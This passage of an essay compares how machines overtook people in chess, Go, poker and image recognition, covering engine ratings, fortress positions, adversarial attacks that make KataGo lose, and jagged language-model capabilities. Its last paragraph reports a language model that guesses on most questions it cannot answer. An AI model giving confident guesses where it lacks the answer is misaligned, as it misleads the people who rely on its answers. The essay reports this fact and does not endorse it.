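Against stronger players the picture was worse. Sonas, in *Are chess computers improving faster than grandmasters?* (2003), collected 742 games from the previous 15 years between people and engines that ranked among the top eight of their time. The engines' performance rating against people rose by about 30 points a year, less than half of the 70 points a year on the Swedish list. The gain was also uneven:

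| Period | Engines' performance rating against people | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–1997 | 2444 | |
| 1998–2000 | 2647 | +203 |
| 2001–2003 | 2709 | +62 |

Even the last 62 points came entirely from games against weaker players. From mid-2001, every engine that entered a tournament against people rated below 2550 won at least four more games than it lost. Players rated 2550 to 2700 kept scoring 35 to 40% against engines, as they had a few years earlier. Sonas (2003) found in *Man vs Machine* that the last seven events between engines and players rated 2700 or higher had all ended level.

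The closest thing in the chess record to a direct test of the forecasting claim is a period of about five years when engines that were already superhuman at short tactics stopped gaining on the best players, even though their ratings against other engines kept rising. Sonas thought the deadlock might well last another ten years. It ended within three, by which time AI Impacts counts engines as having passed the best human rating. This may have been the kind of plateau the model predicts, but it was short, and anyone who extrapolated from it went badly wrong.

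The timing also fits the claim poorly. Home computers had probably passed the best players at short tactics by 1995, yet the largest rise in the table comes after that. The data are also limited. An engine 50 rating points stronger than its opponent would score only 4.6 out of 8 on average in an eight-game match, so a run of tied matches can easily hide a modest lead. Match terms, hardware and opponents varied as well. Measuring a change in the pace of improvement properly would have taken hundreds of games in each period against players of similar strength, and Karlsson predicted in 2000 that nobody would ever play that many.

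Regan provides a check that doesn't depend on who won, using move-quality ratings like those in the comparison of freestyle teams with engines. Some of the estimates for engines playing against people are:

| Year | Engine and event | Estimated rating | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 against Levy | 2120 | ±490 |
| 1983 | Belle at the US Open | 2180 | ±300 |
| 1988 | Deep Thought at Long Beach | 2780 | ±230 |
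| 1997 | Deep Blue against Kasparov | 2850 | ±190 |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz against Kramnik | 3055 | ±140 |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz against Kramnik | 2985 | ±160 |

By these figures, engines gained 600 points in the five years to 1988 and about 200 in the next 18, and Regan concludes that progress flattens over time. But the estimates for Deep Thought range from 2205 to 2955 across its events. The method also compares moves with those of Rybka 3, so it can't distinguish well between players above about 3000, and some of the flattening at the top must come from this limit.

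### Why engine games exaggerate

A gain against engines will probably shrink against people, for two reasons. Sonas points out that an engine searching 17 plies covers everything a 15-ply engine does and more, so it wins often. A person doesn't look 15 plies ahead anyway and may barely notice the difference. Programmers could also buy older programs, find holes in their stored openings, and prepare lines to beat them. SSDF disliked these "killer libraries" and tried to limit their effect by testing each program against many opponents, including old ones the programmer was unlikely to own.

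Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, makes the argument geometrically. Engines share the same strengths and weaknesses, so they differ mainly in one dimension, short-range calculation. Two improvements of one unit each add up to a distance of 2 if both are in calculation, but only √2, or about 1.4, if one is in calculation and the other is in strategy, at right angles to it. Human players differ in many ways at once, which keeps the distances between them smaller. Tomic concluded that the SSDF list rated the best programs too high and the worst too low, so subtracting 100 points from every rating was the wrong correction. He suggested replacing the 400 in the Elo formula with something between 200 and 300 for games between engines. With 250, a score of 80% would mean a lead of 151 points instead of 241.

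Tomic gave no data, but the Stockfish comparison shows the same effect on a smaller scale. The gap between versions 3 and 13 was 631 points when Stockfish played only related engines and 379 when other engines were included. If including other engines shrinks the gap by 40%, switching from engines to human opponents could plausibly shrink it more.

### People improved too

An engine's rating against people also depends on how well the people play, and they were getting better. Bilalić and colleagues compared 11.6 million moves from tournament games between 1985 and 2021 with Stockfish 16's choices. Their sample covered each year's 20 highest-rated players, the 20 best under the age of 20 and the 20 best over 65, along with their opponents.

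The top players' accuracy stayed about the same until the mid to late 1990s, then rose until the early 2010s. Across the whole period, it correlated with the rating of the best available engine at 0.75. But two series that both rise over time will correlate whether or not one causes the other, and the researchers found no clear moment when the top players' progress accelerated. The juniors did improve suddenly, in about 1999, when powerful home computers and the internet were spreading. The record for the youngest grandmaster fell from 15 years and 4 months in 1991 to 12 years and 7 months in 2002.

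An earlier study that Bilalić and colleagues describe gives better evidence that engines caused some of the improvement. During the 1980s, West German players could buy chess computers while Soviet players mostly could not, and the West Germans improved more.

SSDF had to lower its list five years running in the 1980s. General improvement among top players can't explain this, since their accuracy was flat at the time. Players learning to exploit engines might explain it, and Karlsson mentions discarding old games for that reason. General improvement could explain the deadlock from 1998 to 2003, which fell in the middle of a period when top players were getting better. Human ratings are relative, so they don't rise when everyone improves together. Engines may have been improving as fast as ever even though they seemed to have stopped gaining on the best players, who had started training with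 them.

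## Modern engines: positions they misjudge and networks that judge better than they calculate

Engines have pulled far ahead of people since the deadlock ended, but they still misjudge some positions that people find easy. A LessWrong post, *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, puts Stockfish's rating at 3700, more than 800 points above Carlsen's record. That implies an expected score of about 99% against Carlsen at his peak, if engine and human ratings can be compared at that level. The same post shows a position that Stockfish scored as clearly winning for White, even though White can make no progress and someone who has just learned the rules can see why. Chess players call this a fortress, a position in which the side with less material has a defence that the other side can't break down.

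### A fortress, move by move

An endgame problem that Friedel (2017), in *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)*, recommended as a test for engines shows how this happens. White has a king on e2, bishops on c2 and d8, and eight pawns. Black has a king on b5, two rooks, a bishop and eight pawns. By Shannon's piece values, Black is seven points ahead. White can save the game only by giving away both bishops:

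| White's move | Black's reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bishop to a4, check | King takes the bishop | The king is where a pawn can check it |
| Pawn to b3, check | King to b5 | The b-file is blocked |
| Pawn to c4, check | King to c6 | The c-file is blocked |
| Pawn to d5, check | King to d7 | The d-file is blocked |
| Pawn to e6, check | King takes the other bishop on d8 | The e-file is blocked |
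| Pawn to f5 | | The f-file is blocked |

Every White move except the last gives check, so Black never has time to capture a pawn and open a file. The other three files were blocked from the start. The pawns now stand like this:

| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black pawn | a3 | b4 | c5 | d6 | e7 | f6 | g5 | h4 |
| White pawn | a2 | b3 | c4 | d5 | e6 | f5 | g4 | h3 |

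No pawn can move or capture another pawn. Black's bishop moves only on dark squares, and all the White pawns are on light ones. Black's own pawns block its rooks from reaching them. The Black king can't take a White pawn either, because White's pawns attack every square from which it could. Black can put a rook where a White pawn could capture it, but White can leave it alone and move the king back and forth until 50 moves by each side have passed without a capture or a pawn move, which is a draw under the rules.

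The first bishop sacrifice is hard to find, but a beginner can judge the final position by checking whether any Black piece can get through. That check covers every possible continuation, however long. An engine that relies on search and a material count examines continuations one at a time, and in almost all of them Black is two rooks and a bishop ahead when the search stops. The draw under the 50-move rule is 100 plies away. Even if pruning limits growth to a factor of 2 per ply, the engine would have to search about 10³⁰ positions, which would take 80 trillion years at 500 million positions a second. Storing results greatly reduces that number, as it did in Berliner's king-march endgame, but the stored scores all favour Black too.

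Friedel reports that engines playing White choose a different first move and lose. Misjudging a position doesn't always change the result, though. In a better-known position by the mathematician Roger Penrose, engines put Black 25 to 30 pawns ahead but still draw easily as White, because harmless king moves are enough.

Fortresses also occur in games between top engines. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a computer championship game in which Leela Chess Zero had a lost position against Stockfish but drew by building a fortress. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish scored the position at +7. Its score then stayed above +3, which corresponds to a winning chance of roughly 99%, for over 100 moves.

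In a three-minute game in 2008, grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, a leading engine, by locking the position and then twice giving up a rook for a lesser piece. Copeland explains in *10 Positions Chess Engines Just Don't Understand* that the extra rooks were worthless because they had no open lines. Rybka still evaluated them as a winning advantage, so it gave up a pawn to avoid an approaching draw under the 50-move rule and eventually lost. According to AI Impacts, engines had passed the best human rating two years earlier.

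### Why the gap lasted

Stockfish's developers accept a change only after it passes a series of test games between versions of the engine. A commenter on the LessWrong post explains that fortresses are so rare that detecting them has not added enough strength to justify the more complicated code.

As a made-up example, suppose fortress detection saves half a point in one game out of 1,000. Between equal players, that would add about 0.35 rating points, and if half the games are drawn, testers would need about two million games to tell the gain from chance. If the extra code also slowed the engine by 1%, it would lose 0.2 to 1.1 rating points, based on measured gains of 14 to 79 points per doubling. The fix could easily make the engine weaker overall. Testing an engine against closely related engines also hides the problem, because they misjudge the same fortresses.

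Possible rules are easy to think of. A forum user in *Endgame fortress handling* suggested treating a late endgame as drawn if one side leads by more than three pawns and its score improves by no more than half a pawn over the next ten moves. The user expected this to lower the engine's rating by perhaps a quarter of a point and make its play look more human. Grandmaster Miguel Illescas, who had worked with the Deep Blue team, suggested to Murray Campbell a similar rule that there is no win if several of the best moves have exactly the same score and that score stays stable. In a message that Friedel published, Illescas said he knew of nobody who had tried it and suspected that programmers either didn't care about such rare positions or were lazy.

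Some programmers did care about fortresses. Joseph Ellis built Crystal, a version of Stockfish that detects them and prunes more cautiously. Stockfish itself has improved in smaller steps. For a time it used two evaluation functions, a fast handwritten one when the material lead looked decisive and a slower neural network otherwise. The handwritten one evaluated some fortresses badly, so a code change recorded in NextChessMove's *Detect fortresses a little bit quicker* made the engine switch to the network sooner in lines where the pieces only shuffle.

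Stockfish 18 adjusts its evaluations using patterns found during the search, and its developers write that it evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions". Their announcement gives no solve rate, so the improvement could be anything from modest to a nearly complete fix. Version 18 may no longer misjudge the example positions collected with older versions.

### Positions built to fool engines

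Copeland lists ten kinds of position that engines misjudge, and warns that results vary with the engine and the search depth. Two of these kinds, closed positions and permanently trapped pieces, were already among the weaknesses that Müller and Schaeffer describe from the early 1990s. People collect such positions because engines fail on them, so we can't use a low score on a collection to estimate how often engines go wrong in ordinary games, but it can help us find the cause of their mistakes.

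In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause by studying AlphaZero, a neural-network engine from the AI company DeepMind. They tested it on a set of fortresses and Penrose positions and on a smaller set of puzzles that require several correct moves in a row. They then trained another version that could start practice games against itself from the test positions, without being given the solutions.

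| AlphaZero's training | Fortress and Penrose set | Multi-move puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games against itself | 3.64% solved | 11.76% solved |
| Games against itself from the test positions | 96.23% | 76.47% |

The second row is a poor guide to how AlphaZero would do on new positions, because it had practised on the test positions. When Zahavy and colleagues held back some of the fortress and Penrose set, AlphaZero solved 88% of the positions it had not practised. But when they trained it on one Penrose position and tested it on another, it solved only 12%, so the held-back positions probably resembled the ones it had practised. They concluded that nothing fundamental stops an engine from solving these puzzles, and that AlphaZero struggled because it had rarely seen anything like them and its search didn't try enough unusual moves.

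They also summarise tests of Leela by grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson, who altered fortresses by adding or removing pieces. Even the best network failed on some of these positions after a million steps of search. In some cases the search explored the right move too little, and in others it chose the right move but the evaluation was still wrong.

Without any search, Monroe and Chalmers's largest network gave a 76% chance of a draw in the fortress that Stockfish scored at +7, and put 93% of its weight on the only move that held. The LessWrong post states that Leela does no better than Stockfish on fortresses, and Leela's developers made the same complaint in 2018, but this is no longer true of every position.

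In another game between the two engines, Leela trapped a rook by advancing a pawn, and Stockfish's score turned negative only several moves later. When Monroe and Chalmers removed the White pawn that made the trap possible, their network's preference for Leela's move fell from 37% to under 5%. The network was evidently responding to the trap rather than favoring pawn moves in general. These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often the network is right.

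### A learned evaluation and a small search

AlphaZero began with random play and learned chess entirely from games against itself. For any position, its network produces a probability for each legal move and a value between −1 and 1 that predicts the result. The search runs in steps called simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move $a$ with the highest total of

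$$Q(s,a) + C\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average value found so far after move $a$ in position $s$, and $P$ is the probability the network gave that move. $N(s)$ is the number of times the search has visited the position, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times it has tried the move there, and $C$ controls how readily the search explores. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search uses the result to update the averages along the path. After the last simulation, AlphaZero plays the move it has tried most often. Training then brings the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its values closer to the results of the games.

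This search is much smaller than those of earlier engines. In matches that Zahavy and colleagues ran, AlphaZero used 400 simulations a move, which took about a tenth of a second. That is about 4,000 positions a second, whereas Belle searched 160,000 a second in 1980.

A small search is risky when the network's initial probabilities are wrong. Suppose the network gives 99% to a natural move with an average value of 0.2, and 1% to a queen sacrifice that wins. With $C$ at 1.25, the natural move keeps the higher total for about 430 simulations, so AlphaZero would never examine the sacrifice at 400 simulations a move. Belle would have tried it, because it tried every legal move.

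### How bad were early Leela's tactics?

Leela Chess Zero is a volunteer project that recreated AlphaZero's method as free software. ChessBase's *Leela Chess Zero*, an article from the project's early months, reports a test of 100 tactical positions so easy that the tester expected to solve all of them. Firefly, an engine rated only 2250, solved 94. Leela, after two months of learning, solved 41. The tester had over 20 years' experience with engines and had never seen one judge positions so much better than it calculated. Until then, a faster engine with less chess knowledge had usually beaten a slower one with more.

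Forum users also found in April 2018 that Leela did badly on the Reinfeld positions, nearly all of which Deep Thought had solved. One user replied in *LC0 on the WAC test suite, bad results* (2018) that Leela's tactics were weak only compared with other strong engines, and that human masters had trouble outplaying it tactically. By October, Leela Chess Zero's *Achilles heel of Chess engines* (2018) was describing Leela's tactics as far better than people's, though much worse than those of ordinary engines in deep lines. It rated Leela's judgement of pawns and unequal material well above that of ordinary engines.

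*Lc0 with latest test30 nets is vastly superior positionally* (Laskos, January 2019) found Leela about equal to Stockfish 10 in overall strength but much better at positional play. Another user in the discussion had seen Leela lose one game to a long combination and win the next with excellent positional play. If the two engines were equally strong overall and Leela was clearly better positionally, Stockfish must have been better at something else, most likely tactics.

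The networks' design may have contributed. A participant in *Leela is more Chess-domain specific than regular Chess engines* pointed out that Leela's network processed the board in small three-by-three windows, but bishops, rooks and queens act across the whole board. Pins and discovered attacks depend on these long lines, and Leela was known to handle both poorly. Monroe and Chalmers give a similar reason for replacing this kind of network with a transformer, the design used in language models. A transformer can relate any square to any other in a single step.

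### Chess without search

DeepMind researchers took the idea to its limit with a network that examines no continuations. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million games from the online chess site Lichess and had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken one machine about 24 years. A transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict the scores. To play, it estimates the winning chance after each legal move and picks the move with the highest.

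The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 on Lichess over 174 games against people, a rating Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Lichess has its own pool of players, so this rating can't be compared with Carlsen's 2882. They also tested the network on 10,000 puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move was right, and played it against other engines in a tournament. The tournament ratings below can be compared with one another but not with human ratings.

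| Player | Search | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, move probabilities only | None | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, full version | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, move probabilities only | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, full version | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| DeepMind's searchless network | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 seconds a position | 2935 | 100% |

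Even a small search added 693 rating points to AlphaZero and 566 to Leela. Yet a network without search can solve 95% of tactical puzzles, which fits poorly with gjm's definition of tactics as whatever search can settle. The network recognises most of these tactics instead of calculating them, much as a strong player recognises a familiar mating pattern. Its knowledge still came from search, because it was trained on scores that Stockfish calculated by searching.

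A little calculation would prevent most of the network's failures. It receives only the current position, so it can end up in a draw by repetition. When several moves win, it scores them almost equally and may switch between plans without finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues had to add workarounds, including letting Stockfish choose among the top moves when the network was overwhelmingly ahead. Strong players who reviewed its games found that in most of its losses to other programs, a single tactical blunder decided the game.

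The network's rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2299, nearly 600 points lower than against people. Engines may punish its blunders more reliably. Ruoss and colleagues give two other possible reasons. People often resign lost positions that the network might have failed to win, and the two groups of players rarely meet, so their ratings may not be comparable. A smaller version of the network also lost about 500 rating points in a form of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting positions, so its judgement depended on seeing familiar kinds of positions.

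### A small network inside a big search

Stockfish's developers kept their fast search and changed the evaluation. In August 2020 they added a neural network small enough to run on an ordinary processor. *Chess AI* (2021) explains that the network has four layers and its inputs record where the pieces stand in relation to each king. Most moves change only a few inputs, so the engine can update the previous calculation instead of starting again. The network learned to predict the old formula's score after a moderately deep search, so each evaluation already reflects some search.

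The network was about twice as slow as the formula, so its better evaluations had to add more strength than a doubling of speed would. They did, since Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, was significantly stronger than any earlier version, according to its developers. In the error-cost model, giving up search for judgement improves play when strategic errors do more damage than tactical ones. This case fits the model only loosely, because a network trained on search results can also recognise some tactics.

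Stockfish kept its handwritten formula for a few more years as a faster alternative. Lichess' *Stockfish 16.1 is here!* announced the formula's removal, in a release that gained up to 27 rating points, partly from network updates. Stockfish's networks have since been trained on over 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela, so Stockfish now gets part of its judgement from an engine that searches more slowly.

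Leela still trailed Stockfish at difficult calculation after both engines had networks. *Chess AI* reports that Stockfish 14 solved Plaskett's puzzle, a famously hard endgame problem, far more efficiently than Leela. Klein wrote in 2022 that engines combining alpha-beta search with a small network could beat Leela, even on a home computer.

### Machines or search?

Engines that search quickly and use a handwritten evaluation get good at tactics first. Nearly every strong engine was built this way for half a century, so people could easily assume that the pattern applied to machines in general. AlphaZero and Leela learned judgement through training rather than from handwritten rules, and their weakness was tactics.

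The reversal is clearest when Leela is compared with other engines. There is little evidence that it was ever better than people at strategy while worse at tactics. ChessBase's tester expected a perfect score on positions where Leela scored 41%, but nobody gave Leela and strong players the same strategic test. If Leela did pass people at strategy first, it passed them at tactics within months. It also learned long after other engines had passed people, on hardware that let it move quickly through the range of human skill, so there was little time to observe a lag.

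A participant in *STS rating v13.1 for Lc0 0.21.2 with nodes = 1* argued that the positional strength of ordinary engines was mostly a by-product of deeper search, whereas Leela could miss a three-move tactic and still play strongly. The sub-skill that lags therefore depends on what programmers can easily improve, and it can change within a few years, as it did in chess when they began training networks to judge positions.

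## Case studies: Go, poker and image recognition

gjm's comment contrasted chess with the board game Go, whose programs gjm thought were poor at everything on a full-sized board, tactics included, unless they ran on an outrageous amount of hardware. gjm admitted that this knowledge was well out of date. If it was roughly right, Go programs never had a long period of leading people at tactics while trailing them overall.

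Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

### Why search helped less in Go

An empty Go board offers 361 moves. Even when alpha-beta search works perfectly, the number of positions grows by a factor of √361 = 19 per ply, compared with about 6 in chess. At Belle's speed, three minutes of search would reach nearly six plies in Go and between nine and ten in chess. On a 9-by-9 board the factor is 9 and the search would reach nearly eight plies, which may be why gjm limited the remark to the full-sized board.

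Scoring the positions at the end of a search is also harder in Go than in chess. A chess program can get a rough score by counting pieces. In Go all stones are alike, and a group of twenty is worthless if the opponent can capture it. To score a position, a Go program must first work out which groups will survive, and that may take another long search.

Some Go tactics are far too long for a full search but easy for people. In a ladder, one player threatens to capture a group, the other extends it by one stone, and the chase zigzags across the board, sometimes for dozens of moves. A person can follow the forced line to the end, as with Berliner's 19-ply mating combination. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained an AlphaZero-style network on human games and found that it judged ladders correctly only 59% of the time. Mixing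 in transformer layers raised this to 80%.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, AI Impacts, 2020) estimates that Go programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level. The first Go program dates from 1968, and by 1987 programs were probably better than human beginners. The early evidence is poor because programs rarely played in human tournaments.

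The end date, when programs overtook the best human players, is more certain. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in 2016, and beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in May 2017. Three games are too few to show which player was stronger, but by October a new version had beaten the May version in 89 of 100 games. Grace reasoned that if the May version could win even 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version should win more than half.

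### Beating a superhuman program

KataGo, a free program by David Wu, learned Go by a method similar to AlphaZero's and is much stronger than any person in ordinary games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program only to beat it, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Their attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could run KataGo's network on any position, but had no access to its internal workings. Training started against early, weak versions of KataGo, then moved on to stronger ones, and then to versions that searched more.

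The first attacker won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then restricted when KataGo could pass, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new attacker against the patched program, and this one found a much more serious weakness.

The new attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of connected stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures all of it. For most of the game KataGo estimates its winning chances at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The table shows how often the attacker beat the original, unpatched program. A visit is one step of KataGo's search, like a simulation in AlphaZero.

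| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best people, and 10 million visits take more than an hour a move even on expensive home hardware. The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet the attacker loses to human amateurs. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle. Grace's argument for 2017 assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, which is probably a safe assumption for programs designed to play good Go.

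People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone.

The capture is tactical by gjm's definition, because a player can work it out move by move. But KataGo's mistake starts with its network, which rates the ring as safe. If the network is confident enough, the search probably spends very little time on lines where the ring is captured, just as AlphaZero could miss a queen sacrifice that its network rated at 1%. The ring is more like a chess fortress than like the strategic weakness of early engines, because it rarely matters in ordinary games.

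### Later defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with rings of stones. The old attacker soon stopped winning, but after the attacker was trained further, it won 47% of its games against the new network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. One was this extra practice, after KataGo had done much more of it. Another was nine rounds in which they alternately trained an attacker and a defender. They also built a new program with a transformer, in case the fault lay in the usual small-window network, the kind early Leela used. They then trained new attackers against each defence:

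| Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attackers used some version of the ring. The defences helped, particularly when KataGo searched more. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the attacker in the first row won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits. Training the attacker in the third row took about a quarter of the computing power used to train the defender. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from training a program only against itself. The transformer failed too, which suggests that the usual network design isn't the cause.

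Ju and colleagues got a more encouraging result with their mixed network. In 24 recorded games by the original attacker, it cut the probability of falling for the attack from 70% to 24%. But earlier defences had also worked against a known attacker, and this test did not include attackers trained against the new network.

KataGo has also moved to transformers since these experiments. In its announcement *Transformers are here*, the Go analysis service AI Sensei says the new networks make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. That would be a tactical improvement in a program that had been superhuman overall for years.

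In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 without the ring trick. Pelrine had beaten KataGo years earlier, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called Shin the first person to do so. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, reports that Shin had a handicap of two extra stones at the start of each game, worth about 17 points. He also had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and couldn't calculate during his turns.

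Shin planned to keep his lead by avoiding fights. According to the same report, when KataGo starts a fight or leaves a group undefended, a human opponent can be almost certain that it has a good reply ready. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, describes the deciding game as a contest for territory with no fierce fighting in the middle. This resembles the quiet play that people used against chess engines in the 1990s, and suggests that top players now consider fighting KataGo's greatest advantage. It isn't evidence of whether Go programs passed people at tactics before they passed them overall, since KataGo had long been ahead at both.

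### Poker: good odds, poor reading of opponents

In limit Texas hold'em, each player has two hidden cards and shares up to five face-up cards with the others, and the rules fix the size of each bet. Asher Ellis's *AI Performance on Human Tasks* traces how programs learned the game. In 1997 the University of Alberta's program Loki estimated its chance of being ahead by counting the hidden hands that would beat its own and those that would lose to it. It played better than average, but not at a world-class level.

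Loki's count was correct but left out the opponent's betting habits, as an example with invented numbers shows. After the first three shared cards, an opponent could hold any of 1,081 pairs. If 108 of them beat the program's hand and the rest lose to it, the program has a 90% chance of being ahead. But suppose the opponent raises, and only raises with the best 200 pairs. Those include all 108 that beat the program, so its chance of being ahead drops to 92 in 200, or 46%.

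Later versions of Loki had a basic model of their opponents, but the model failed against anyone who changed strategy during a game. In 2002, another Alberta program, PsOpti, assumed that its opponents played optimally. Gautam Rao, a strong player, beat it by exploiting its inability to adapt. PsOpti's developers concluded that modelling opponents would "almost certainly be necessary" for a program to surpass all human players.

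They turned out to be wrong about limit hold'em. The method that succeeded, counterfactual regret minimisation, has a program play against itself and record how much better each alternative action would have done. If $R(a)$ is the total regret for not having chosen action $a$, the program next chooses $a$ with probability

$$\frac{\max(R(a),0)}{\sum_b \max(R(b),0)}$$

Suppose a poker program would have been 30 chips better off calling, 10 better off raising, and worse off folding. It then calls 75% of the time and raises 25%. Over many rounds, its average strategy approaches one that no opponent can beat in the long run. In 2015, the University of Alberta's Cepheus used a faster variant of this method to solve limit hold'em almost exactly. A program that adapts to a weak player's mistakes can still win more from that player, but Cepheus can avoid losing without adapting to its opponents.

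Poker programmers got around the lagging sub-skill, reading people, whereas in the error-cost model progress stalls until the lagging sub-skill improves. Anyone who had forecast superhuman poker by asking when programs would learn to read people would have been waiting for a skill the programs didn't need.

Ellis counts 18 years from above average to superhuman, from Loki in 1997 to Cepheus. But Cepheus was unbeatable, which is a much stricter standard than being better than the best people. Alberta's Polaris had already narrowly lost to two professionals and then beaten a team of six, in a project that Ellis dates to 2007. If superhuman only means better than the best people, the progress took about ten years. Programs have since beaten professionals at harder versions of poker. Libratus won at two-player no-limit hold'em, where players choose the size of their bets, in 2017, and Pluribus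 won at the six-player game in 2019.

### Images: dog breeds before context

In the ImageNet challenge, which began in 2010, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The winning error rate fell from 28% that year to 16.4% in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won. In February 2015 a Microsoft system reached 4.94%, just below the reported human rate of 5.1%.

According to Ellis, the Microsoft researchers compared their system's errors with people's. People mostly confused similar categories, such as dog breeds, or forgot that a category existed. The system failed more often when the right answer depended on context or an abstract understanding of the scene. Since their overall scores were almost level, the system must have passed people on fine distinctions before it passed them on the whole test. Nobody seems to have established when a system first did this, but it can't have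 been long before one passed people overall, because the best system of 2012 still made more than three times as many errors as people.

A 2011 experiment showed a related weakness. Researchers gave people and a program the same examples of two types of image that differed in how shapes were arranged. People had an average error rate of 13.7%, while the program's was 50%, no better than guessing, because it measured small patches and did not represent symmetry or alignment.

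Ellis's dates also provide a rough check on whether progress slowed as machines passed people. The best error rate fell from twice the human rate to the human rate between 2013 and 2015, then to half the human rate by 2017. These dates show no slowdown, though dates in whole years would hide a small one. Progress below the human rate is also hard to interpret. An analysis of a 2016 system with a 3.3% error rate found that only 43% of its errors were real mistakes. The others came from wrong or ambiguous labels, so its true error rate was about 1.4%.

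These classifiers learned only to choose a label. Many newer systems also learn from text, so the 2015 errors don't show what machines now find difficult in images. The classifiers beat the human average on ImageNet, but that didn't make them reliable. Wang and colleagues note that even the best were not consistently superhuman, and that small, deliberate changes to an image could still fool them.

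### How much four cases can support

| Task | Early strength | Late weakness | Time to cross the human range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Calculating short lines | Long-term judgement | 49 years, from beginner to above the best human rating |
| Go | None clear | Ring-shaped groups, ladders | More than 30 years, from beginner to better than the top player |
| Limit hold'em | Working out the odds | Reading opponents | 18 years, from above average to unbeatable |
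| ImageNet | Fine distinctions, such as dog breeds | Context | 4 years, from twice the human error rate to half of it |

The times in the last column cover different ranges of skill, so they don't show that later tasks went faster. The claim that machines pass people on some sub-skills first is also almost impossible to refute, because unless machines pass people on every sub-skill at the same moment, someone can always pick out the first one in hindsight. A useful rule would let forecasters predict which sub-skill will lead and for how long.

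One possible explanation is that machines do better than people at exact calculation and at tasks where they have many labelled examples, and worse where the answer depends on the wider situation. Chess, poker and ImageNet fit this fairly well. Early Go programs don't, because they were also poor at calculation, and Leela's weak tactics in 2018 directly contradict it.

Even if all four cases had fitted the rule, they would be weak evidence, because a rule that holds for only 47% of tasks would still fit four randomly chosen tasks about 5% of the time. These four weren't chosen randomly, since writers pick tasks where machines eventually won and good records exist. Ellis had planned to time the crossing in several tasks, but switched to comparing strengths and weaknesses, partly because researchers had often tested programs only against experts, leaving no record of when machines passed beginners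 or average people.

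## Benchmarks: how uneven today's general-purpose AI is

Chess engines and poker programs each perform one task, while a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can attempt almost any task that people can put into words. Its capability profile therefore covers far more sub-skills. Researchers often call this profile "jagged" because models do very well at some tasks and fail at others that people find no harder.

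O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traces the term "jagged intelligence" to a July 2024 post by Andrej Karpathy, one of the founding researchers at OpenAI. Karpathy's example was that the best models could solve complex maths problems but might get wrong whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Ethan Mollick replied that a 2023 paper he had co-written on how AI affects consultants' work had already described a "jagged technological frontier". Karpathy answered that he might have come across it.

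The weak spots have moved since then. *The Shape of AI*, in Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, notes that hard maths lay outside the frontier until recently. AI systems now prove theorems that had been open for decades. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a model that had already helped solve long-standing open problems and scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced maths problems.

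Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, still often guesses when it should decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks it second among all models for accuracy on a test of factual knowledge, but it guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

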